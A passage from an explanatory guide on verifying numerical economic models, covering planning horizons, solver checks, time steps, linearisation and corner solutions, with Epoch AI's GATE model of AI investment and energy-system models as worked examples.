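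### Cutting off the future

A planner's problem may have no final year, but a solver needs a finite list of numbers, so the modeller has to cut off the future somewhere. Suppose a planner has a fixed stock of 100 sacks that neither grows nor spoils, values $c$ sacks at $\ln c$, and counts each year 95% as much as the one before. Over $T$ years the planner maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.95^{t-1}\ln c_t \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = 100$$

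At the best plan, an extra sack must be worth the same in every year, so consumption falls by 5% a year. Making the total come to 100 gives first-year consumption of

$$c_1 = 100 \times \frac{1-0.95}{1-0.95^{T}}$$

The table also shows the result for a more patient planner, who counts each year 99% as much as the one before:

| Years counted | Sacks eaten in year one, discount factor 0.95 | Sacks eaten in year one, discount factor 0.99 |
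|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 160 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| No end | 5.0 | 1.0 |

If the real problem has no end, a ten-year cut-off makes the less patient planner eat two and a half times as much in the first year as they should. The error comes from the cut-off, because 12.5 is the exact answer to the ten-year problem. In an AI model, a short horizon leaves out most of the benefits of automation, so it would usually make the best level of investment look lower than it is.

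In the last years of any finite plan, the planner has no reason to invest, because nothing afterwards counts. GATE plans for 160 years and reports only the first 80 to keep those distorted years out of the results. Epoch AI tried longer horizons and found that the results hardly changed.

How long the horizon must be depends on the discount rate. GATE's default is 5% a year, less 0.25% for population growth, so the years after year 160 hold only 0.05% of the total weight. If a user instead chooses a discount rate of 3% and population growth of 2%, those years hold about 20% of the weight, and a test at the default settings is weak evidence that the horizon is long enough for these settings.

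### Running the checks

1. Start with a case whose answer you know. Wiggins advises anyone who writes an estimator to invent data from known coefficients and see whether the program recovers them. A planner model needs a simplified version with a formula. If the automated share in GATE stays at 10% for ever, the economy should settle into an ordinary growth model in which investment in conventional capital is 0.35 × (0.065 + 0.0025) / (0.065 + 0.05), or about 20% of output. The inputs are capital's share of income, its depreciation rate, population growth and the discount rate, and adjustment costs lower the answer only slightly. A solver that gives 35% has a serious fault. One that gives 20% may still go wrong once automation starts, which is the hard part of the problem.

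2. Tighten the tolerance tenfold, then a hundredfold, and raise the step limit to match. The headline should settle down, as the household's saving does at 50. Record which rule ended each run, because a run that hit the step limit hasn't converged. If the model has an inner loop, tighten that first. Knittel and Metaxoglou set theirs to as little as $10^{-16}$. This check exposes early stopping but not a wrong hill, because a stricter solver only climbs the same hill more exactly.

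3. Measure how far the plan is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. For choices over time, the condition is the Euler equation, which requires that moving a little consumption from one year to the next brings no gain. In the fixed-stock example, next year's consumption must be 95% of this year's. A plan to eat 10 sacks in both years fails, because someone who eats 10 next year should eat about 10.5 now, so the Euler error is about 5%. Small errors in every year rule out most early stopping. They don't rule out a local optimum or a short horizon. They also miss waste. A planner with no end date who eats 2.5 sacks in the first year and 5% less each year after that has no Euler errors at all, and never eats half the grain. At a choice stuck at its limit, such as zero, the condition takes a different form.

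4. Fix the headline at another value and solve for everything else. For GATE, this means holding AI investment in 2025 at $3 trillion, letting the solver choose the other numbers, and comparing the planner's total welfare with the $25 trillion plan. This is McCullough and Vinod's fourth check applied to a planner. If welfare is higher at $3 trillion, the headline is a solver artifact. If it is lower, that is good evidence that GATE really favours the larger sum, and the size of the difference shows how strongly.

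5. Use many starting points, and make them very different from each other. Fifty starts near today's saving rate would all lead the household with two peaks to 50 sacks. For an AI model, the guesses should include plans with almost no AI investment, plans that invest heavily at once and plans that wait for decades. Knittel and Metaxoglou suggest a histogram of the final objective values. If the values don't pile up at a single point, look at how much the headline differs between the local optima. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since in one of Dubé and colleagues' examples every starting point led to the same wrong answer.

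6. Try a second solver, preferably one that works differently. Some methods don't use slopes at all, which helps when the objective has kinks, as GATE's does at the automation threshold. When two solvers disagree, calculate the objective for both plans with the same precise code. The plan with the lower value can't be the optimum, though the other may not be either. A second solver is no help if the error is in the objective itself. With a loose inner loop, a method that didn't use slopes usually went wrong in Dubé and colleagues' tests too.

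7. Double the horizon and compare the early years. Repeat this at the lowest discount rate and the fastest growth that the model allows, because distant years count for most there.

8. Change the parameters slightly. In an early version of GATE's documentation, Epoch AI recommended this for unintuitive results, on the grounds that a large change in the output would point to a solver problem. The current documentation keeps the warning about optimisation errors but not the advice. A jump can also have an innocent cause, because a small change in a parameter can make one peak overtake another of almost the same height.

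The last check takes little work, but a solver can pass it and still be badly wrong. The ten-step solver that starts from 90 returns 83 sacks when the best plan is 50. If the household's second period counts for 1% more, the best plan rises to 50.2 sacks, but the solver still returns 83. GATE's headline result has changed little under some larger changes to the model. Potlogea and Ho found that reducing the planner's estimate of the returns to research hardly moved first-year investment, which dropped to 15% of output only when they added doubts about automation. Random solver noise is therefore unlikely to explain the $25 trillion figure. The solver could still be making the same error in every run, and fixing investment at $3 trillion would be a better test for that.

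People also tend to check results that surprise them. If GATE's solution had been to spend an unsurprising $600 billion on AI in 2025, few readers would have asked whether the solver had stopped at a local optimum instead of the global one.

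## Checking time steps, grids and approximations

A solver can find the exact optimum of the equations it is given even when they differ from the equations in the paper. The paper's equations treat time as continuous, but a computer has to move through it in steps. A modeller may also replace a curved relation with a straight line, which is much easier to solve. Tighter tolerances and more starting points don't expose these errors, because every run solves the same altered problem.

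### What a time step does

Take the earlier growth equation with $r$ equal to 1, which is $\dot{A} = 0.5A$ and takes $A$ from 1 to 148 in ten years. The simplest numerical method, Euler's, calculates the growth rate at the start of each step and keeps it unchanged until the step ends. Because $A$ grows during the step, the method always lags behind:

| Length of step | $A$ after ten years |
|---|---|
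| One year | 58 |
| Six months | 87 |
| Three months | 111 |
| One month | 134 |
| Exact | 148 |

Discretisation error is the gap between the stepped answer and the exact one, and feedback makes it larger. With $r$ at 1.1, one-year steps give 120, while the exact answer is 1,024. When growth reaches infinity at a fixed date, a long step can skip that date, and the model then continues with finite values.

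A one-year step can be correct. If the 50% came from annual data, so that capability is 1.5 times as large after a year, then 58 is the right answer and the continuous equation overstates growth. The modeller has to know whether the parameters describe annual or continuous growth.

### Ten-year steps in a climate model

DICE, a climate-economy model that the economist William Nordhaus first built in 1992, has a social planner much like GATE's. The planner chooses how much the world consumes and how far it cuts carbon emissions, and the most important output for policy is the optimal carbon tax. The 2007 version used ten-year time steps. In *Open science is necessary*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2012) solved the continuous-time model implied by its parameters, using steps of one year, six months and three months. All three step lengths gave the same path of taxes, and the 2007 version's taxes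 were roughly 50% higher.

Nordhaus knew that a ten-year step would make the climate respond too slowly to emissions, so he added approximations to reduce the lag. But these also made carbon dioxide emitted between 2035 and 2045 increase warming between 2025 and 2035, before it was emitted. This probably explains part of the higher tax, because a planner who discounts at 5% a year gives 63% more weight to harm that arrives a decade sooner.

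The error mattered outside academic economics because a US government working group had used DICE2007 as one of three models for estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of emissions. Cai, Judd and Lontzek could find the error only because Nordhaus had published the details of his calculations, and they praised him for doing so.

The 2016 version of DICE has five-year steps. Cai's (2025) review, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, puts the effect of the old ten-year steps at up to roughly 50%, compared with an annual version. It also cites work by Folini and colleagues, who compared DICE-2016's climate equations with detailed climate models and found them badly calibrated, a fault that shorter steps would not have revealed.

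### One-year steps in GATE

The GATE model uses one-year time steps. According to *GATE*, other ways of dividing up time give similar answers if the steps are short enough, but the paper gives no figures for this and does not state whether one year is short enough.

The cost formula for chips, in which faster growth of the stock means a higher price, suggests that in the headline year it isn't. Suppose the planner spends the whole $25 trillion on chips in 2025, which makes the stock 6.45 times as large before wear. With a one-year step, GATE compares the entire purchase with the stock in January. With six-month steps, the chips that arrive by June count as existing stock when the planner buys more in July, so the July purchase is a smaller expansion and costs less per chip. Here is the cost of the same purchase if the stock grows by an equal percentage in every step:

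| Length of step | Cost of the same chips ($ trillion) |
|---|---|
| One year | 25 |
| Six months | 5.8 |
| Three months | 3.1 |
| One month | 2.2 |
| Continuous | 1.8 |

The same chips, under the same cost formula, cost about fourteen times as much with one-year steps as in continuous time. The step matters far less in an ordinary year, when adding 30% to the stock costs 0.69 times the stock's value with a one-year step and 0.63 times in continuous time. The assurance in *GATE* is believable for such years.

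We can't tell from this arithmetic what the planner would spend if GATE ran in monthly steps. With cheaper chips, it might spend less for the same stock or buy far more. At a steady growth rate, $25 trillion would multiply the stock by about 23 in continuous time, compared with 6.45 with the one-year step. The headline result depends partly on the length of the step, and measuring how much would require re-running the model.

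The one-year step may be closer to the truth than a shorter one, because factories take years to build and a chip installed in January does nothing to help a factory expand by June. But in that case the year is an assumption about the chip supply chain, and it belongs in the equations as a delay with a value that people can dispute. The step was presumably set to a year for convenience, since a model with monthly steps would have 9,600 numbers to optimise instead of 800.

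### Grids over tasks and shocks

GATE also replaces a continuous range of tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest for AI, with discrete points. Its code uses 20 points to assign digital workers and 100 points to assign people and add up output. Each of the 20 points represents 5% of all tasks. If the computing power needed to match a person rises evenly on a logarithmic scale across the range, each of these points needs about three times as much as the one before it.

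A coarse grid can make smooth progress look lumpy. If a program automated tasks one whole grid point at a time, a 20-point grid would raise the automated share in steps of 5 percentage points. By the hand formula for output, a step from 10% to 15% adds about 10% to output, while a step from 10% to 11% adds about 2%. Growth on the 20-point grid would come in bursts, and the year of a burst could depend on where the grid points lie.

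In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub found GATE's curves on the website "too jagged for my taste" and suggested a little smoothing, as long as Epoch AI was open about it. He did not suggest a cause. The task grid could produce the jaggedness, but so could one-year steps, the kink at the automation threshold or a solver that stops early. Running the model with 40 grid points and then 80 would test whether the grid is responsible. If it is, the jags should become smaller and more frequent. If they stay the same size in the same years, something else is the cause. Smoothing the curves before running this test would hide evidence of the cause.

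The range of a grid matters as well as its spacing. Cai, Judd and Lontzek later built a version of DICE with random shocks to economic growth. In theory the shocks follow a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, but the computer replaces it with a finite set of values. Cai explains that the planner's expected welfare is finite only because those values are bounded. Modellers testing a model like this should widen the range as well as add points between the existing ones. If the headline result keeps changing as the range grows, the model has no stable answer for a finer grid to approach.

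### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Linearisation replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at a chosen starting point. Economists usually choose the steady state, where the economy would settle if nothing disturbed it. Many log-linearise, which means they use the logarithms of the variables so that the line relates percentage changes. The line and the curve are nearly the same for small movements, but the error grows with roughly the square of the distance from the starting point, so a movement ten times larger brings an error about a hundred times larger.

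GATE's solver uses the full nonlinear equations, so linearisation can't distort its results. Linearisation is common in other models, though, and it can reverse a comparison. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two households harvests 150 sacks of grain and which harvests 50. If they agree to pool the grain, each eats 100 sacks whatever happens. If they don't, each faces a gamble that, with a utility function of $2\sqrt{c}$, is worth as much as a certain 93.3 sacks, so pooling is clearly better.

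Log-linearising the pooling rule around 100 sacks each replaces the ordinary average of the two harvests with an average of their logarithms. Each household then gets $\sqrt{150 \times 50}$, or 86.6 sacks, which is more than 13 sacks below its true share of 100. Anyone who puts 86.6 into the utility function will conclude that the households should not pool their harvests.

The same problem arose in international economics, where countries in several published models appeared better off when they could not fully insure one another against bad years. Kim and Kim (2003), in *Spurious welfare reversals in international business cycle models*, used a model of two producing countries to show that conventional linearisation alone can create such results at reasonable parameter values, and proposed a correction for the bias.

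This error is hard to spot because the rest of the output can look fine. Kim, Kim and Levin (1999) found in *Inaccuracy of Loglinearization in Welfare Calculations* that log-linearising gave accurate averages and variances but badly wrong welfare. They thought economists should abandon all welfare calculations based on log-linearisation. A modeller who tests a linearised planner model only on its average growth rate could therefore accept it and still get the planner's ranking of policies wrong.

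### Government spending when interest rates are zero

The longest argument over linearisation concerns the government spending multiplier, the amount by which output rises when a government spends one more dollar. *When is the government spending multiplier large?* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, 2009) studies it in New Keynesian models, in which firms adjust their prices only slowly. In a simple version, the multiplier is 1.05 in normal times. Extra spending pushes up inflation, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates, which holds back private spending.

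When interest rates are stuck at zero, the central bank does not respond to higher government spending. The resulting rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so private spending rises too. In a larger model, the multiplier starts at about 1.6 and peaks at about 2.3 if government spending rises for 12 quarters while the interest rate stays constant. A multiplier that large would make government spending very effective in a deep recession. Christiano and colleagues solved the simple model with a linear approximation around the steady state.

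*Some unpleasant properties of loglinearized solutions when the nominal rate is zero* (Braun, Boneva and Waki, 2015) solves a similar model without linearising it. For a range of realistic parameter values, the multiplier is below 1.05 even at a zero interest rate. In some cases, a cut in labour taxes raises employment but the linearised version predicts a fall.

Much of the difference comes from one term, the cost to firms of changing their prices. As a share of output it is

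$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma}{2}\pi^{2}$$

where $\pi$ is quarterly inflation and $\gamma$ measures how costly price changes are. This curve is flat at zero inflation, so its linear approximation there is zero at every rate of inflation. At first sight that seems harmless. With their estimate of 458 for $\gamma$, and prices falling by 0.25% a quarter, roughly the fall in inflation during the recession after 2008, the cost is only 0.14% of output.

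A multiplier depends on changes, though, and the cost curve is no longer flat at −0.25% inflation. If extra government spending raised quarterly inflation by 0.1 percentage points, the cost of changing prices would fall by about 0.1% of output. The linear version leaves out this effect. Its size depends on $\gamma$. Braun and colleagues also quote estimates of 162 and 94, which would shrink the effect to between 0.02% and 0.04% of output.

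They attribute some of the disagreement to parameter values rather than linearisation, because they fitted their model to a recession in which output fell by 7% and annual inflation by only one percentage point. With the resulting parameter values, the multiplier is small under either method if people expect interest rates to stay at zero for less than five quarters or more than seven.

Other economists disagree about how much linearising a model matters. Lindé and Trabandt (2018), in *Should we use linearized models to calculate fiscal multipliers*, found that when interest rates stay at zero for a long time, the multiplier is much smaller in the full model than in the linearised one, and they warned against the linear method in such cases. Gauti Eggertsson and Sanjay Singh (2019) compared the exact solution of a New Keynesian model with its log-linear approximation. They found that the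 two differed only modestly, even for a slump as deep as the Great Depression, and gave the same predictions about the multiplier. Christiano and Eichenbaum had earlier found two solutions in a model like that of Braun and colleagues. They argued that people could arrive at only one of these by learning, which behaved much like the linear version.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differ in how firms change prices and in how long interest rates stay at zero. The terms that linearisation drops are therefore large in some models and small in others, and a linearised model alone can't show which is the case.

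### Hulten's theorem and small estimates of AI's effect

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect uses a first-order approximation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect over ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15%. This gives a total productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

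Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, justifies multiplying the two. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the size of the gain times that activity's sales as a share of GDP. No other feature of the economy affects the result, including how easily one task can replace another and how workers move between jobs.

The important word is "small". Suppose AI makes people more productive at 20% of tasks, and nobody changes jobs. The next table compares Hulten's rule, applied to percentage changes, with the exact CES answer for GATE's default ρ of −0.65 and for a ρ of 0.5, which makes tasks easy substitutes:

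| Productivity on the affected tasks | Output by Hulten's rule | Exact output, ρ = −0.65 | Exact output, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.019 | 1.019 | 1.020 |
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 10 times | 1.58 | 1.30 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 1.40 | 51 |

For a 10% improvement, the choice of ρ hardly matters. For a tenfold improvement, Hulten's rule overstates the gain by almost a factor of two if tasks are complements and misses close to half of it if they are substitutes. For a thousandfold improvement, the rule is too inaccurate to be useful.

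The rule fails because it holds the affected tasks' share of the economy at 20%. When tasks are complements, the ones that AI speeds up become cheap, and spending shifts to the others. After a tenfold improvement with ρ at −0.65, the affected tasks make up 5% of the value of output, so improving them further adds little to output. With ρ at 0.5, their share rises to 44%, so each further gain is worth more than the last.

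David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general case in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). The effects that Hulten's rule ignores depend on how easily firms and consumers can substitute, how industries supply one another, and how freely workers and capital can move. By their estimate, these effects roughly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The table also omits the movement of workers, which matters a lot. If people could switch to the tasks that needed them most, the tenfold improvement would multiply output by 1.38 with ρ at −0.65 and by 2.8 with ρ at 0.5.

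A second-order approximation, which adds a term for the curvature, gives 1.96 for the tenfold case with ρ at 0.5, fairly close to the true 2.05. With ρ at −0.65 it gives 1.20, which is better than Hulten's 1.58 but too low. In that case it also wrongly predicts that output falls once productivity on the affected tasks has risen more than about sevenfold.

None of this overturns Acemoglu's estimate, because running his inputs through the exact CES formula with any ρ between −0.65 and 0.5 changes the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. His figure is small because he expects AI to affect few tasks over ten years and to save modest amounts on each, so those two inputs are the ones to debate. The approximation becomes a problem when someone uses it with much larger inputs, for instance to estimate the effect of AI that does a fifth of all work at a tenth of the cost.

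### Running the checks

1. **List what the computer version changed.** Write down the length of the time step, the number and range of grid points, and every relation that the modeller replaced with a simpler one. For GATE the list is short: one-year steps, 20 and 100 task points, and 160 years instead of an endless future.

2. **Halve the time step, then halve it again.** First make sure that the solver converges on the original version, because twice as many steps means twice as many numbers to optimise, and a solver that stops early could hide or mimic the effect of the step. Convert every yearly rate properly. A loss of 30% of chips a year is a loss of 16.3% every six months, not 15%.

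3. **Keep real delays fixed in calendar time.** If chips bought this year become useful next year because delivery takes a year, they should still take a year when the step is six months. Otherwise the test changes the step and the delivery time together, and a difference in the headline could come from either.

4. **See whether the changes shrink.** With Euler's method, each halving should roughly halve the remaining error once the steps are short enough. That gives a cheap estimate of the exact answer: double the result from the shorter step and subtract the result from the longer one. In the growth example, monthly steps give 134.1 and half-monthly steps give 141.0, which points to 147.9. The exact answer is 148.4. If successive changes do not shrink, the step is still too long or the model has a jump in it.

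5. **Double the grid, and then widen it.** Look at the year of the headline result as well as its size. GATE's forecast of 23% growth is a forecast for 2027 in particular, and a coarse grid could shift a burst of growth into a neighbouring year.

6. **Compare each approximation with the exact solution at the distance where the headline lies.** Testing a linear rule on a 2% change is no help if the model goes on to apply it to a tenfold one. When the full model is too hard to solve, solve a small one exactly, such as two groups of tasks and a single year, and see how far the approximation drifts there. For any comparison of welfare between two plans, use the full utility function and check that the grain adds up.

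7. **Report the change in the headline.** A sentence such as "investment in 2025 is $25 trillion with one-year steps and $9 trillion with six-month steps" (the second figure is invented) would tell readers more than an assurance that finer steps give similar answers. If the change is larger than the effect that the modeller wants to discuss, the headline should be a range, or should wait for a finer version.

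## Recognising corner solutions

Even when a model's equations are right and solved exactly, the answer can depend on a tiny difference in cost. This usually happens at a corner solution, an optimum where some choice is at its limit, such as zero or everything. In an interior solution, no choice is at its limit.

Slopes show which kind a model has found. Suppose a planner chooses $x$ between 0 and a maximum $M$ to make the objective $f(x)$ as large as possible. At the best choice $x^*$, the first-order conditions are

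$$f'(x^*) \begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } 0 < x^* < M \\ \le 0 & \text{if } x^* = 0 \\ \ge 0 & \text{if } x^* = M \end{cases}$$

At an interior solution, a small change in $x$ brings no gain, but at the upper limit a further increase would usually still help. The household that saved 50 of its 100 sacks was at an interior solution. When every sack was worth the same to it, the household saved all 100, and the slope there was still 3. A test that only checks whether every slope is zero would wrongly reject that answer.

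### All coal or all nuclear

Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity. Coal power costs 50 a unit and nuclear power costs 51, however much of each the country uses. The cheapest plan is to get all 100 units from coal. If the cost of coal rises by 3%, to 51.5, the cheapest plan is to get all 100 units from nuclear.

The country has little reason to care which mix it chooses. At the original costs, a plan with $x$ units of coal and $100-x$ units of nuclear costs $50x + 51(100-x) = 5{,}100 - x$. The all-nuclear plan costs only 2% more than the all-coal plan, which is the cheapest, and every other mix falls in between.

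The flip happens because the unit costs are constant. If each extra unit of either kind costs 0.1 more than the one before, perhaps because the best sites go first, the country uses both and adjusts gradually:

| Starting cost of coal | Units of coal, constant costs | Units of coal, rising costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 55 |
| 50.9 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 51.1 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 51.5 | 0 | 47.5 |

### Sudden switching in energy models

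Many energy models are linear programs, in which every cost and limit is a straight-line relation. If a linear program has a best plan, at least one best plan is at a corner of the set of possible plans, so sudden switches between plans are normal in these models.

In the early 1980s, a corner solution caused a public argument. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre in Austria, had spent seven years and about $6.5 million on a study of the world's energy future. One widely publicised conclusion implied that the world had to build a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, traced the large role of fast breeder reactors to a 2% cost advantage that the modellers assumed would begin 25 years later. He also found that the energy supply results nearly duplicated the input assumptions.

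Both findings are what a linear program with growth limits should produce. Modellers limit how fast each technology can expand, or how much fuel a region can mine, because otherwise the whole system would switch at once. In the coal and nuclear example, a limit of 60 units on coal gives 60 units of coal and 40 of nuclear. The 60 is an input, although the result looks like a balanced mix. If the modeller also limits nuclear to 70 units, raising the cost of coal to 51.5 cuts coal from 60 to 30. This switch is smaller than it would be without the limits, and the limits determine the mix both before and after it.

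Häfele and Rogner (1984) defended the study in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*. They agreed that in such models "the slightest advantage of one path over another makes the solution flip", but said they had known this all along and had used the model to keep large amounts of regional data consistent, not to forecast. They also argued that Keepin's simple cost comparisons ignored real limits. In the region that included Western Europe and Japan, coal could not replace nuclear power at any price, because mining and imports were already at their maximum. Those maximums came from expert estimates of what mines could produce and ports could handle.

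This is a fair defence of the limits, but it supports Keepin's main point. If the limits decide the mix, the mix is only as well supported as the limits are, and running the model adds little evidence. Growth limits can also be too tight, and many forecasts of solar power turned out far too low.

### Britain's power stations as a test

A least-cost model might still be a good guide if real energy systems end up near the cheapest path. Trutnevyte (2016) tested this on Britain's electricity from 1990 to 2014 in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*. She gave a least-cost model the actual fuel prices, building costs and demand, as far as records allowed, and compared the cheapest path with the real one.

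The real path cost 16% more than the cheapest path at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 12% more at 8%. Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate with different costs, demand and technical assumptions. The gap was always between 9% and 23%, so errors in the data probably don't explain it.

The main difference was that Britain built gas power stations rapidly in the 1990s, while the cheapest path had more coal and nuclear. The model's optimisation took into account the rise in gas prices after 2000, which real investors did not foresee. The government also wanted new companies to compete with the old ones, and the regulator let distributors pass the cost of the new gas contracts on to customers, despite evidence that the new plants might cost more than those they replaced.

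Some of the gap therefore comes from what the model left out. It included no policies on air pollution or climate, ignored the costs of pollution and nuclear waste, and moved in five-year steps. Trutnevyte also took the plants' running costs from studies made in the 2000s, because there was hardly any earlier data. But an AI model with an all-knowing planner leaves out similar things, including rivalry between companies, politics and investors' ignorance of the future.

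Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal plans for each set of inputs, with total costs within a chosen margin of the lowest. Across these plans, the capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. The plans covered the real path's costs and emissions, which the cheapest plan alone could not. For total cost, this was partly guaranteed because she set the margin at the largest gap she found between the real path and the cheapest plan. In a conference paper with almost the same title, Trutnevyte found that plans for 2010 to 2050 costing up to 17% more than the cheapest plan also used significantly different technologies.

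### Mapping the near-optimal plans

For a linear program, the set of near-optimal plans has an exact definition, which *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, a 2023 study of net-zero energy systems, writes as

$$\mathcal{F}_{\varepsilon} = \{x : Ax \le b \ \text{ and } \ c \cdot x \le (1+\varepsilon)\,c^*\}$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $Ax \le b$ collects all the limits, $c$ holds the unit costs, $c^*$ is the lowest possible total cost and $\varepsilon$ is the extra cost the modeller will accept. If coal costs 50 per unit and nuclear costs 51, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% allows any plan with at least 50 units of coal, and 2% allows every plan.

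Varying the costs doesn't find these plans. If a modeller raises the cost of coal from 50 to 51.5 in a thousand steps, the model returns only the all-coal and all-nuclear plans, never the 50–50 plan that costs 1% more than the best. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) makes the same point about cost sweeps in general, and adds that the plans a sweep finds may not be near-optimal at the original costs.

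The standard alternative is modelling to generate alternatives. The modeller first finds the lowest cost, then sets a cost limit above it and searches within that limit for plans that are as different as possible. Engineers were using such methods to plan water supplies by the early 1980s. In 2011 Joseph DeCarolis applied one to US electricity and produced nine plans that cost up to 25% more than the cheapest.

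Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, did this for a European power system with no carbon emissions. Their model divides Europe into 100 regions and follows supply and demand every two hours for a year. The cheapest system costs €246 billion a year and gets 55% of its electricity from offshore wind. For each of several levels of extra cost, they searched for the least and the most of each technology that a plan could contain:

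| Extra cost accepted | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar |

The cheapest plan gets more than half of its electricity from offshore wind, but a plan with no offshore wind costs only 7.5% more. Every plan within 10% of the lowest cost has more than 500 GW of wind power (onshore or offshore), some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines. These shared features are much safer conclusions than the exact mix in the cheapest plan.

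Ranges for single technologies don't show which combinations are possible. Europe can do without onshore wind or without offshore wind, but not without both. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) identifies possible combinations by finding the boundary of the whole near-optimal region and then sampling plans from inside it.

Neumann and Brown mapped near-optimal plans under a single set of cost assumptions, which shows how much the choice of plan matters if those assumptions are right. They recommended combining this method with one that varies the costs and so shows how the best plan depends on uncertain inputs.

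### Carbon removal and the discount rate

Changing the discount rate can move a model from one corner solution to another, even if no cost changes. Suppose a planner can meet a climate target by cutting a ton of emissions now for $100 or by removing a ton of carbon dioxide from the air in 50 years for $300. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $300 in 50 years is equivalent to $111 today, so the planner cuts emissions now. At 3% it is equivalent to $68, and at 5% to $26, so the planner removes the carbon dioxide later.

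The switch comes at a discount rate of about 2.2%. If both costs are constant, the plan uses no carbon removal below that rate and only carbon removal above it. Rising costs and limits on removal make the switch more gradual, but a higher discount rate still favours waiting. Economists disagree about discount rates by more than the gap between 2% and 3%, so a plan that relies heavily on removal may reflect the chosen rate more than the technology. Such a plan is also hard to correct if removal turns out to cost $1,000 a ton.

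### People and AI systems in GATE

GATE isn't a linear program, and its planner has many reasons to choose a mixture, but a few of its relations are linear. One is that, on any task AI can do, the work done is the number of people plus the number of digital workers. The two are therefore perfect substitutes, like coal and nuclear power in the example.

An extra worker adds less to output on a task that already has many workers. With the default ρ of −0.65, the value of one more worker is proportional to the number already on the task raised to the power −1.65. If an automated task has ten times as many workers as a task that only people can do, moving a person to it would reduce that person's contribution by 98%, so the best number of people on the automated task is zero.

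According to *GATE*, people should spread evenly over the tasks that AI can't yet do, and the solver applies this as a rule. The rule is right when digital workers are plentiful, but it may be wrong for tasks that AI has only just learned. By GATE's formulas, when AI can do 20% of tasks, the hardest of them takes about $10^{21.8}$ operations a year to match one person. Even ten times the starting stock of computing power would match only about 16 million people on such tasks, while 1% of the world's tasks would occupy 36 million people if everyone spread out evenly, so some people should keep doing these tasks. If the code removes them anyway, GATE understates output in the early years of automation.

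In the *GATE* paper, Epoch AI describes perfect substitution as a simplification, and expects a model in which AI gradually becomes a better substitute for people to give similar predictions. The launch announcement gave the assumption as one reason for the unrealistic first-year spending, since real AI systems would also need equipment such as robots.

### Why training falls to zero

GATE's clearest corner solution comes once AI can do every task, when the computing power that the planner devotes to training new systems falls to zero. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic in the model's FAQ, because more training might help AI do valuable work that people can't do at all.

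Training falls to zero because the formula for automation stops at 100% of tasks. After that, more training can't automate anything, and it takes computing power away from digital workers who produce output. The planner would choose a negative amount of training if that were possible. GATE's training total also never shrinks, so the planner doesn't need new training to maintain it.

The equations suggest that training should fall to zero somewhat after full automation. With the bonus for letting models think longer, a training total of $10^{34}$ operations is enough for AI to do every task, but the hardest tasks then need 100,000 times the normal computing power to run. Each tenfold increase in training cuts that multiple a hundredfold, so training should remain worthwhile until the total reaches $10^{36.5}$. If training stops as soon as AI can do everything, the solver or the code may be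 faulty.

This corner could also affect the headline figure of $25 trillion, because growth after full automation is much of the return on the planner's investment. GATE probably understates that growth because it leaves out any benefit from training beyond human ability.

### Is the first-year jump a corner?

Spending 24% of world output on AI in one year is, strictly speaking, an interior solution rather than a corner, because the planner could spend more or less and the utility function keeps consumption above zero. The last dollar spent on chips should therefore be worth exactly a dollar.

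Only adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, keep the purchase to about five times the starting stock. If all $25 trillion goes on chips, these costs make the last one cost about 1,700 times its list price. For the plan to be optimal, the planner must value that chip this highly. Without adjustment costs, the planner would keep buying until chips were worth only their list price, and at that price $25 trillion would buy 2,500 times the starting stock.

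Because those costs rise smoothly, the answer doesn't jump from one extreme to the other. If every chip became worth half as much to the planner, the planner would buy just over a fifth fewer and spend 60% less. The exponent in the cost formula matters far more. If the planner still values a chip at 1,700 times its list price, raising the exponent to 5, the highest GATE allows, cuts spending from $25 trillion to about $11 trillion. Lowering it to 3, the minimum, raises spending to about $115 trillion, which is more than the world produces. The planner would have to stop before reaching that figure, because people need to consume some of what is produced and each extra chip is worth less when there are many. Adjustment costs would then no longer determine how much the planner spends.

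GATE's $25 trillion headline figure for AI investment may involve a real corner solution in conventional investment. Much of the money for AI comes from conventional investment, which cannot fall below zero. Replacing the ordinary capital that wears out in a year costs about $29 trillion, close to the AI figure. If conventional investment is zero in 2025, the planner has used up its easiest source of money, and any further AI spending has to come from consumption. In that case, the $25 trillion depends partly on how quickly an economy can move workers and materials from maintaining buildings to building chip factories, which GATE does not model.

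### Finding and testing corners

1. **List every choice at its limit.** Do this for every year, not just the headline year. Look for very small numbers as well as zeros, because some solvers keep every share above zero and show a corner as 0.0001, or as a share that keeps shrinking when the solver runs for longer. Include limits inside the equations, such as GATE's cap of 100% on automation.

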